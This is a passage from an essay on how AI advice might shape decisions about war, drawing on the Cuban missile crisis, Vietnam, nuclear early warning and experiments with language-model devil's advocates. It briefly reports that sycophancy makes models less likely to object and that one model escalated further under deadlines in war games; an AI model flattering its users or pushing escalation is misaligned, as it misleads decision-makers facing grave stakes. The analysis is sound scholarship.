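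A supplier that has watched a competitor lose government work after a dispute could hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its model is unsuitable for predicting an adversary's intentions. Companies that depend on one powerful customer may keep quiet for the same reasons as the employees Morrison and Milliken described. There is no public evidence that any AI supplier has withheld such a warning.

Agencies also gain less from having separate systems if those systems come from the same supplier. If the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department all adapt one company's model, their assessments may differ in tone and emphasis but share an error that none of them can detect. This becomes more likely with each supplier that a government excludes.

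## Time pressure and reading the adversary

A decision group can question rival assessments only if it has time. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy and his advisers had about a week to decide what to do about Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, which gave them time to change their minds. On the first day most of them favoured an air strike, but by the fifth Kennedy had settled on a naval blockade. A modern AI system could have offered an assessment within minutes of the first photographs of the missiles, which might have improved the debate or ended it too soon.

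### Five days of argument

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy on the morning of 16 October, and the group later called ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council) met before noon. Kennedy said near the end of the meeting, "We're going to take out these missiles." The advisers mostly discussed how much to attack: the missile sites alone, the airfields and air defences as well, or the whole island.

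That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested a blockade to stop more weapons arriving. Over the next few days George Ball, the under-secretary of state, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy took up the argument. Others worried that the Soviet Union would respond by seizing West Berlin. On 19 October the advisers split into groups, wrote out the cases for a strike and for a blockade, and exchanged papers to criticise them.

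Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October. The next day the general who would have commanded the air strike told him that it could be expected to destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

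The group moved towards a blockade mainly because its members argued about what would follow a strike and whether a surprise attack was right, not because they had better data. New photographs that week showed sites for longer-range missiles, and analysts concluded that some of the missiles could soon be ready to fire. Both findings strengthened the case for attacking quickly. Kennedy said in a television interview that December that if the group had needed to act in the first 24 hours, it would probably have chosen less prudently.

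A fast, confident assessment could therefore have done the most harm on the first day. If Kennedy had asked a model how best to destroy the missiles, it would probably have compared air strikes. A ranked list with estimated losses would have given a strike an early advantage over a blockade, which nobody had yet worked out. But if someone had asked what could go wrong, an early calculation that some missiles would survive might have weakened the case for a strike before anyone became attached to the idea.

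AI could not have supplied facts that nobody had collected. U-2s had not photographed western Cuba for more than a month, partly because officials feared losing one, so faster analysis of the pictures would have saved perhaps a day. American officials also didn't know that Soviet troops had nuclear warheads on the island, including dozens for short-range weapons they could have used against an invasion.

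A model might not have predicted the missiles either. On 19 September, Sherman Kent's office at the CIA judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put them in Cuba, partly because it was not known to have placed such missiles outside its own territory. A model that relied on precedent could easily have made the same prediction.

### A 1997 replay with an imaginary AI

The idea of giving ExComm an AI adviser is much older than ChatGPT. Berkoff (1997) asked how AI would have changed American decisions in the missile crisis and the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Berkoff, a US Army major, wrote the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, as a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

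He examined each crisis at three levels: the leader's habits of thought, the dynamics of the advisory group, and the routines of a large organisation. He picked out decisions he thought problems at each level had made worse, then reasoned, without running any program, about what would have happened if everyone involved had had an AI assistant. His "AI model" was a list of abilities he expected future systems to have, including rapid searches, simulations, profiles of foreign leaders and impartial advice based on probabilities.

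Berkoff thought the assistant would have slowed Kennedy down on the first day by showing him the Soviet point of view and some less confrontational options. It would have pressed ExComm to revise its two-week timetable when intelligence showed it was too long, to find out who controlled the warheads, and to make contingency plans for nuclear war. It would also have warned Kennedy that the US Navy's standard procedures for hunting submarines and boarding ships were more aggressive than he intended.

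Berkoff concedes that if AI had revealed the warheads in Cuba, the deadline would have come sooner, which could have "catapulted" ExComm towards an air strike. Elsewhere he argues that AI would have steered the group away from a strike by showing that some missiles would survive it. Both effects are plausible, and he has no way to tell which would have been stronger.

In the second case, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, a day after the CIA had reported that war was unlikely. The agency relied heavily on Israeli intelligence, which was also wrong. American officials did not expect Egypt to start a war it would lose, but President Anwar Sadat wanted to restore his country's pride and strengthen its position in negotiations. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not taken seriously the idea of "starting an unwinnable war to restore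 self-respect".

Berkoff thought AI would have pieced together the signs of the attack. He also thought it would have offered Kissinger's crisis committee a milder option later that month, when the committee took about an hour to put American forces on a higher nuclear alert as a signal to Moscow.

These conclusions mostly follow from Berkoff's assumptions. He defines his assistant as impartial and well informed, so it corrects almost every bias he describes. A real system in 1973 would have read the same Israeli reports as the CIA, and perhaps the agency's own 1971 handbook, which claimed that Arab soldiers were unfit for modern war. Berkoff also knew how both crises had ended. He acknowledges that engineers can build their biases into software and that officials can manipulate it for political ends, but he never replays a crisis with a system that gives confident but wrong advice. His thesis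 is more useful as a guide to when advice could have mattered than as evidence that AI would have improved that advice.

### Does AI save time or use it up?

HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), from a research centre in The Hague, says AI can shorten the time for decisions. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says AI in early warning and surveillance could instead give leaders longer to decide, and so greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Both claims can be true because AI can affect several parts of the time available.

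Suppose a group must act within T hours. If its staff need A hours to analyse the situation and C hours to check the analysis, the time left for the group to deliberate is

D = T − A − C

In an invented example, T is 48 hours, analysis takes 20 and checking takes 4, which leaves the group 24 hours. An AI system cuts the analysis to 2 hours, but officials need 10 hours to check its work, so the group now has 36 hours. But if the group believes that the adversary is also using AI and could attack within 20 hours, it has only 8 hours left, even though its staff are working faster.

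In the Carnegie workshop on a Taiwan crisis, the experts took time to question and check their hypothetical AI assistant. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that such systems produce new information as well as sorting what already exists, and that people then have to authenticate it and combine it with everything else they know. They warn that a government slowed by this work may lose the initiative and spend the crisis reacting. But the same delay could give a group time to drop a bad first idea, as ExComm did.

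Fake material could take up even more of the group's time. The workshop considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials might soon suspect it was fake, but members of Congress and the public could already be demanding a tougher response. The group would then have less time to decide, and would have to spend some of it checking the video.

The shortest deadlines come from warnings of a nuclear attack. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the system did not use machine learning but that the case shows the danger of trusting such a warning. Developers would have to train an AI version largely on simulated attacks, because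 there are hardly any real ones. If officials trusted it completely, they might reduce the number of people on duty, or an officer in Petrov's position might believe a false warning.

An accurate system could still help a great deal. It might recognise a false alarm within seconds, or detect a real launch earlier and leave more time to respond. Horowitz argues that the effect will change as a technology matures. At first, people may expect too much of it and check its output too little. Later, it may become better than they believe, and they may waste time checking output they could safely accept. He also says there is too little evidence to judge empirically how AI affects nuclear stability, since governments have barely begun to introduce it.

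*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. If real advisers reacted the same way, AI analysis would make them more cautious, at least when they knew AI had produced it. That caution would have been useful during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, but it could be disastrous if an AI warning were correct and the group waited too long to act.

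A group that saves time on analysis could act sooner instead of debating longer, especially if its leader has already announced what he wants. Deadlines can also affect the advice, since GPT-5.2 escalated further in Payne's games when it faced one. ExComm had a week to argue largely because Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret. Today a newspaper or a foreign government could use AI to search commercial satellite images and reveal the missiles first, and the public would start demanding action before the group had compared its options.

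### When the adversary may also be using AI

On 27 October 1962, during the missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. ExComm had planned to bomb the site responsible for any such attack. Its members had to guess whether Khrushchev had decided to escalate. In fact, Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without approval from Moscow. Kennedy did not order the strike, and the crisis ended the next day.

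If an adversary used AI in its air defences or command system, a group in Kennedy's position would have to consider that the attack might be a software error, as well as an order from the top or a local officer's decision. Each calls for a different response. Chivvis and Kavanagh draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that people tend to see an opponent's actions as more coordinated and deliberate than they are. They fear that confidence in AI will strengthen this tendency, so that leaders assume a machine's aggressive move was part of its design.

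In the workshop, the experts received intelligence that China had put an AI system in charge of some decisions, with no human in the loop. They found it very hard to interpret China's intentions because they could not tell whether a person or a machine was behind each move. Signalling also became harder, because a government can offer a private concession to a leader who wants a way out but may not know whether a machine will recognise the offer.

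Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg presented national security experts with a scenario in which a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon used AI than when the accident involved only human operators. The researchers conclude that such experts forgive machines less readily than people. Another possible reason is that the experts saw putting an unreliable weapon near foreign troops as a reckless choice by the rival's government.

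Because of this difference, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks advises states to be hesitant about deploying systems that are less accurate than people, and to investigate AI errors openly. Her advice appears in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy recommendations edited by Erskine. The experiment dealt with a weapon rather than advice, and nobody has shown that a government would be equally unforgiving if its adversary attacked because of a mistaken AI assessment, though blaming the software seems unlikely to calm many victims.

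A state might also publicly hand decisions to a machine, because leaders can make a dangerous threat believable by giving up some control over whether they carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with the image of two drivers heading towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve. One of them can win by throwing away the steering wheel where the other can see it. An automatic system for launching nuclear weapons could make a threat believable in the same way. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker if a nuclear attack had cut off the leadership.

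Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested such threats on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he threatens a nuclear strike but keeps the final decision. In another, an AI system will launch the strike automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the one Putin controlled.

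| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

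The second public sample and the members of parliament read milder wording, which did not say that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The members of parliament are the closest of the three groups to real decision-makers. They did not think Russia was more likely to carry out the automated threat, but fewer of them were willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. The politicians may also have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

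The effect among politicians was small, at 0.18 of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also knew that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, and a real decision group would rarely have that certainty. Explicit nuclear threats of either kind also had a drawback for Russia, because they made the public see it as more dangerous and want to spend more on defence.

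An adversary's AI made British politicians more inclined to back down before anyone had died in one set of experiments, but made American experts more inclined to retaliate after an accident in the other. The experiments studied different people and scenarios, so the contrast is only suggestive. It suggests that automation could be tempting as a threat but very dangerous once something goes wrong.

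### Could AI help leaders see an adversary's fear?

On the first evening of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy wondered aloud why Khrushchev had taken such a risk. When he said it was as if the United States had suddenly put a large number of missiles in Turkey, Bundy replied, "Well, we did, Mr President."

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI could help leaders make this kind of connection. A security dilemma arises when one state arms itself out of fear and frightens another into arming too. Holmes and Wheeler want leaders to show "security dilemma sensibility", which means accepting that an adversary may be acting from fear and that their own actions may have contributed to it. In the summary that Erskine edited, they suggest that AI could search historical and current data for patterns that human analysts miss. They illustrate this with thought experiments on the missile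 crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Khrushchev had reason to fear another invasion of Cuba after the Bay of Pigs, and the United States had far more nuclear weapons that could reach its opponent. A model asked to explain the crisis from the Soviet side could have set out both points on the first morning, when Kennedy was talking about air strikes. Language models are good at explaining an opponent's view, and a chatbot would not look disloyal for trying.

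But a list of plausible fears does not show which one matters most to the adversary, or what would satisfy it. On 27 October Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev would withdraw the missiles unless the United States removed its own from Turkey. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev well, disagreed. He thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy followed Thompson's advice and publicly offered a promise not to invade Cuba, but he also privately offered to remove the missiles from Turkey, so nobody can be sure whether the public offer alone would have been enough.

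Holmes and Wheeler accept that AI cannot replace this kind of knowledge. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they want it to complement human judgement, because a machine does not feel the fear or trust that influences a leader. They also warn that relying on it too much could make diplomacy impersonal, even though leaders often build trust by meeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further and advises governments to use AI for narrow questions and leave an adversary's intentions to human judgement. It is concerned that leaders who use AI to reduce their uncertainty also add a new uncertainty about when the system will fail.

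That advice is probably too strict if it rules out asking a model for several explanations of an adversary's behaviour. It makes more sense as advice against asking for a single verdict that the adversary is afraid or about to attack. An explanation based on fear can also be wrong. In 1973 Sadat was planning a war while his ambassador at the United Nations, who knew nothing of the plan, kept working for peace. A system that gave weight to those diplomatic efforts would have helped the deception.

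Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's collection, is more worried about the weapons used alongside AI. Non-nuclear weapons such as precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons can threaten a country's nuclear forces, which already makes deterrence more fragile. When a country faces such weapons, a false AI warning might persuade its government that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate. An adviser who understood the adversary's fears would have little time to explain them. Zala therefore wants to restrict officials to certain uses of AI-assisted warnings, such as helping forces evade an attack.

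Luba Zatsepina objects that states will compete for better AI in nuclear command and control, and that this arms race will make their decisions less predictable. This is a forecast, and the race might not involve a chatbot that helps a president think about Khrushchev. But a government that wants to know what an adversary fears will also want to track the adversary's missiles and submarines. The adversary will see a system that could help destroy them, and it can't tell whether the analysts using that system are looking for reassurance or for targets.

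How badly an adversary reacts may depend on whether it believes its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. Horowitz expects states that are confident of this to take fewer risks with AI, and states that doubt it to be more tempted by systems that escalate at machine speed. Zala says AI could make states more confident by detecting unusual patterns that might reveal a threat to their forces. He also recommends using the same techniques to check that states are keeping arms control agreements, which would give both sides evidence about each other before a crisis.

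## Using AI to argue against the group

An adviser who tells a president that his plan is a mistake may lose influence, access or his job. These risks don't apply to a model, which is the main reason to hope that AI could make war less likely. At the final meeting on Iran, for example, only Vance was willing to make his own case against attacking, but an aide could have read out a model's case.

Institutions assigned people to argue against the group long before AI. The Catholic Church used to have an official, popularly known as the devil's advocate, argue against each proposed saint. Janis recommended that leaders assign someone a similar role at every meeting on a major policy. Giving people this role has had mixed results, partly because it is easy to ignore a dissenter who risks nothing by disagreeing.

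### Why appointed dissenters often fail

A devil's advocate should expose weaknesses that the group did not want to look for, and show members with private doubts that they are allowed to disagree. There is some evidence that this works. In a 1986 study by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups that used a devil's advocate on a business case made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

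The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thought the technique lacked something that real disagreement has. In experiments published in 2001, she and her colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which a member was assigned to argue it. Sincere dissenters led the others to produce more ideas and more original ones, while assigned advocates tended to make them think of more reasons for what they already believed. In one version, the group knew that the advocate really held the assigned view, but she still stimulated less thought than a dissenter who had not been assigned the role. Nemeth did not measure whether the groups decided correctly.

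One reason may be that people learn from the fact that a sincere adviser objects, as well as from his argument. Suppose a leader thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and an adviser objects to 60 per cent of bad plans and 20 per cent of good ones. His objection should raise the leader's estimate that the plan is bad to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so his objection alone should leave the estimate at 50 per cent. Only his argument can change it, and a busy leader may not listen closely.

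A model told to disagree is in the same position as the appointed advocate. An objection from a model that wasn't told to disagree would be more informative, but sycophancy makes such objections less likely.

### George Ball and Vietnam

Lyndon Johnson treated George Ball, his under-secretary of state, as a devil's advocate, although Ball sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam. In October 1964 Ball finished a memo of more than 60 pages in which he questioned the assumptions behind American policy. He doubted that bombing North Vietnam would rescue the weak government in the South, and he argued that each escalation would make the next one harder to avoid. He gave the memo to Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, but Johnson did not receive it until late February 1965, after he had approved a sustained bombing campaign.

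On 1 July 1965 Ball tried again, proposing that the United States cut its losses and look for a negotiated way out. Bundy advised Johnson the same day to "listen hard to George Ball and then reject his proposal". On 21 July Ball told Johnson that the United States could not win, and Johnson replied that withdrawing would destroy the country's credibility. A week later, Johnson announced an increase in American forces from 75,000 to 125,000.

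Johnson called Ball his devil's advocate. Ball later wrote that the label protected him because it explained his dissent to outsiders, but he resented the suggestion that he had only been playing a part. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy at the State Department and the White House, argued in 1968 that the arrangement suited everyone, because Ball could feel that he had spoken up and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the case against the war. George Reedy, Johnson's press secretary, thought the others discounted Ball's objections before he made them.

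If Thomson and Reedy were right, the group's dissenter made escalation easier by letting the others believe they had tested the plan. An AI devil's advocate could do this even more conveniently, since an aide could attach a page of its objections to every proposal and the leader could later say he had considered them.

AI might have helped with the delay, because in October 1964 Johnson could have asked a model for the case against bombing instead of waiting for someone to pass him Ball's memo. But by July 1965 he had heard Ball's arguments in person, from a man he knew and respected, and they did not change his mind. The political scientist Larry Berman concluded in 1982 that Johnson had largely decided before the July meetings and used them to build support. If Berman is right, Johnson already had the kind of dissent a model could have offered.

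### Models in the role

People often argue superficially for a case they don't believe, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). Models may avoid this weakness because they can write a fluent case for almost anything. Researchers have now tested whether that helps groups.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each person made a prediction and then saw one from an AI tool called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case in a chatroom, members could change their answers, and the majority's answer became the group's decision. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp without any Black defendants who had relatively few earlier offences. In the cases used in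 the study, it was right for 37.5 per cent of those defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others.

In some groups, GPT-3.5 also played devil's advocate. It challenged either the majority's first opinion or RiskComp's prediction, and it either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout. Only the version that challenged RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 of a standard deviation, or at most about 7 percentage points on a typical case. This result could be due to chance, because it was close to the usual threshold for significance and was one of four versions tested.

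Arguing against the majority, as a devil's advocate traditionally does, had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were not persuasive enough, or that the challenge lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. No version reliably stopped groups from following RiskComp when it was wrong. The successful version helped mainly with the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on, and did little for other kinds. It had access to RiskComp's predictions but not to how the researchers had trained RiskComp. An advocate meant to challenge an AI assessment of a foreign army would likewise need information about the data behind that assessment.

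The groups that worked with the successful advocate did best, but their members rated their own performance lowest of all. They also found their teammates' information less useful than members of groups without an advocate did. Leaders who judge a procedure by how the meeting felt may therefore drop the one that works.

A later experiment produced a much larger improvement. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. The task was another hidden profile, with the decisive facts divided among the members. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. After each new message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative, and it stepped in if the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100. It had no access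 to the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

Without AI, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent). With AI, they did so in 26 of 46 (57 per cent), whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI. The AI facilitator in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* had not significantly improved groups' choices.

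It is not clear how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because the same groups also received summaries and prompts. Part of the gain may also come from groups agreeing more often, since a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous. The odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were more than four times as high with AI. In a cabinet that already agrees too readily, a tool that makes agreement more likely could do harm. Groupthink usually starts with members leaning towards the same wrong choice, but in this task the members' information pointed them towards different candidates.

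None of the groups described so far had a boss. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The researchers gave them different instructions so that the seniors would favour a safe option and the junior a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it.

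In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o objections in private, which it reworded and posted as its own. The researchers had proposed this second arrangement in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025). They expected it to protect juniors best because the seniors would not know that a colleague disagreed.

Having the AI relay juniors' objections made them feel less safe to speak, rather than safer. Their ratings of how safe they felt averaged 4.3 out of 7 without AI, 4.1 when the AI made its own counterarguments and 3.2 with the relay. Their satisfaction with the process was 3.8 without AI, 4.9 with counterarguments and 2.9 with the relay. Juniors who used the relay watched the seniors dismiss their ideas as machine output. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Each AI arrangement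 had only 12 juniors, so the averages are rough, but the interviews are consistent with them.

The juniors who benefited from AI mostly felt less alone. "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion," one said in the team's earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). But across the 2026 experiment, about 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preference. The experiment shows that people can feel better heard without having much more influence. It can't show whether following the junior would have been wiser, because the tasks had no right answer.

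The seniors' attitude is not unusual. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people were less willing to adopt expressions from partners they believed were AI, though the difference shrank when AI agents made up much of the group. In a meeting about war, relaying a doubt through a model would also hide who held it. A president should worry more about a doubt if he knows it comes from the one official who has negotiated with the enemy's generals.

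The evidence that AI dissent improves decisions comes from groups of equals working on questions that, unlike whether to start a war, have a checkable answer. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts* notes that research on AI devil's advocates has concentrated on such questions. Studies of unequal groups, which are more like a president and his advisers, have so far mainly measured how people felt.

### Dissent that favours war

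A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group prefers, and sometimes the group prefers restraint. On 20 October 1962, after Kennedy had settled on a blockade of Cuba, a model in this role would have had to argue for an air strike. AI dissent reduces the risk of escalation only if groups lean towards force more often than they should, or if the case for force is usually the weaker one.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that counterarguments from a model could reverse people's judgements in moral dilemmas, especially when people were unsure or found the decision hard. The dilemmas were abstract ones about runaway trolleys, but members of a group deciding on war also have good reason to be unsure, and a well-written case for attacking could persuade those who had been holding the others back.

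People who challenge official estimates have sometimes made an enemy look more dangerous than it was. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dispute its estimates of Soviet power. Most of the panel's members already thought the agency was too complacent, and later evidence showed that several of their claims about Soviet weapons were exaggerated. Douglas Feith's Pentagon office promoted a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and he defended its work as healthy criticism of the CIA.

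It would be better to ask the model for the strongest case for each option, including doing nothing, before the leader states a preference. The model's position then wouldn't depend on the group's, and the leader would have less opportunity to request objections only to the options he dislikes.

### Keeping judgements separate

Dissent is easier to find if advisers form their own views before they hear anyone else's. Several simple procedures could help them do so or make an AI assessment easier to question. Nobody appears to have tested any of these procedures with a group deciding on the use of force.

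Advisers could write down their judgements before they see the AI assessment. This addresses conformity, because someone who has read a confident forecast can no longer say what they would have thought without it. In Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 experiment, participants conformed much less if they had written down their own answers before hearing the group's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them decide before seeing it. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People liked them less, a pattern that *Is That Clear?* (2026) also finds in its review of earlier research.

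Advisers who write down an answer first may still change it when an AI disagrees. Participants in the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues also answered first, and they reversed themselves in most of the cases where the robot disagreed. The record is useful mainly to the leader, who can see how many advisers reached a conclusion independently and how many changed their answers towards the model's. In the earlier example with five advisers, the majority view was more reliable when it was based on their first answers than when it was taken after they consulted the shared model.

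The answers should probably stay sealed until the group has exchanged its information. In 2010 Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts and made worse decisions. A political difficulty is that written doubts about a war can leak, so an adviser may write what he would like historians to read.

Using separately built systems can keep one model's error from misleading everyone, but only if the systems make different errors, and often they don't. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Two models from rival suppliers are therefore better than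 one, but a leader should not treat their answers as independent.

People also have to decide what to do when AI systems disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams did well when the systems agreed and the team switched to the shared answer. When the systems disagreed, teams had to think harder, made more mistakes and more often passed up good advice. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people also made better use of the advice in two of three tasks when the AI advisers all agreed. A war cabinet could take a split between systems as a sign that the question is uncertain. Tired people could also ignore both systems, or pick the one they like.

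Requiring an assessment to state its confidence and sources helps keep caveats from being lost as a report is passed upward. In research described in *Is That Clear?*, people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as by saying "I'm not sure". Explanations are a poorer safeguard because they can make people more willing to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. A list of sources is more useful than an explanation if someone reads the sources.

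Briefing leaders on the system's limits is one way to address the belief that it is nearly infallible. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, recommended in 2024 that experts offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI-assisted intelligence. Such briefings would be easy to give, but a general warning may achieve little, since a similar one did not stop participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study from deferring to the AI. A briefing could even increase over-reliance, which Horowitz and Kahn found was greatest among people who knew a little about AI. An hour's instruction might move a wary leader into that group. It would be more useful to show leaders questions the system had got wrong that were similar to the one they faced.

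### Making challenge routine

Procedures fail if the leader does not want to hear the result. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo, who contributed to the research project Erskine led, therefore argues that governments need education, challenge and suitable institutions together. Each is weak alone, because analysts need to understand a model's flaws well enough to know what to ask, and they need to work in an office where they can ask it without being punished.

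Heng observes that analysts and leaders need to learn different things about AI. Analysts have to understand how a model's training data can skew its output, while ministers have to recognise false confidence and remember that a model may have missed the one clue to an enemy's intentions. Since few ministers will sit through a course, Heng suggests role-playing games and specially written fiction. In one existing game, Intelligence Rising, players lead countries such as the United States and China and decide how to use AI. Designers could adapt it to a decision on war in which the AI recommendation is wrong. Heng accepts that training can also make people complacent or overconfident.

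He wants staff to treat AI output like another analyst's work, which colleagues may dispute. Governments could use red teams, groups that attack a plan or an assessment as an adversary would, and could set one AI system to criticise another's conclusions. The American intelligence agencies' research arm is already developing software, under a programme called REASON, that points out overlooked evidence and weak reasoning to analysts drafting reports. Using AI to criticise drafts is more modest than using it to oppose a president, but probably more promising, because the criticism arrives before anyone senior has taken a position and the analyst can check it.

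Heng draws heavily on British experience after the Iraq war. John Chilcot's official inquiry criticised both the intelligence and how ministers had used it. In response, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook, *The Good Operation*, in 2018. It gives everyone involved in planning an operation the right to challenge, and explains how to make a "reasonable challenge". It also tells planners to bring in outside views and use red teams and wargames, even under time pressure. Heng thinks the same principles would work against automation bias. In 2022 the ministry added an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which tests assumptions for the defence secretary.

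Heng warns that officials can ignore such a red team if it sits in an obscure corner of the organisation, but that if it is too close to the people it criticises, it may start to think as they do. He also wants an audit trail that shows who used AI at each stage of an assessment. He thinks close allies could slow a decision too, because an ally that distrusts an AI assessment may refuse to join an operation until someone has checked it. This check has limits, since in Trump's war with Iran the ally was the one proposing the attack.

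There is little evidence on whether these institutions improve decisions. Israel set up a devil's advocate unit in its military intelligence after the surprise attack of 1973, but the unit did not prevent the surprise attack of 7 October 2023. That is only one failure, and successes would be hard to see because historians rarely write about wars that were avoided. Jeremy Heywood, then Britain's most senior civil servant, told Parliament that the lesson of Chilcot was more about the "culture and spirit of challenge" within meetings than about which meetings officials held. *The Good Operation* can give officials permission to object, but it cannot make a prime minister welcome their objections.

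### Supporting judgement or wearing it away

Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto and another contributor to the project, makes a case for AI support that does not depend on dissent. She points to interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and staff officers, which suggested that they relied on professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Vold considers intuition unavoidable when time is short, and wants AI to improve it rather than overrule it.

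She proposes that AI could rank possible courses of action, so that staff develop only the most promising, and help commanders picture a complicated situation, for instance with diagrams. It could also detect exhaustion. Advisers arrived at the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001 visibly short of sleep, and people in that state often don't notice how impaired they are. A watch that tracks sleep and heart rate could alert them, provided they agreed to wear it and nobody else saw the data.

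Vold says she is identifying possible benefits, not recommending that governments adopt the systems. The fatigue monitor seems the safest of her ideas because it doesn't involve assessing the enemy. Ranking the options is riskier for a decision group because it saves time by discarding alternatives early. In October 1962, that could have eliminated the blockade before Kennedy chose it. Leaders rarely get the practice with feedback that builds reliable intuition, though commanders can get it in exercises.

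Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, thinks this kind of support endangers the judgement it is supposed to help. He considers two principles from the just war tradition, which sets moral conditions for fighting. A state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, and it should not use limited force that is likely to escalate. Applying either principle requires a forecast, which seems like an ideal task for AI. Renic accepts that humans have a dismal record at such forecasts, with leaders overestimating their chances throughout the history of war.

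He objects that success has no fixed meaning that a model could learn from. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A system that counts tanks and money also leaves out morale and luck. And a leader who receives a precise probability may stop asking what he is trying to achieve. In Vietnam, American officials measured progress by enemy deaths and neglected the country's history and politics. If NATO had consulted an AI before intervening in Libya in 2011, the AI would surely have correctly predicted a quick military victory, but the country fell apart afterwards.

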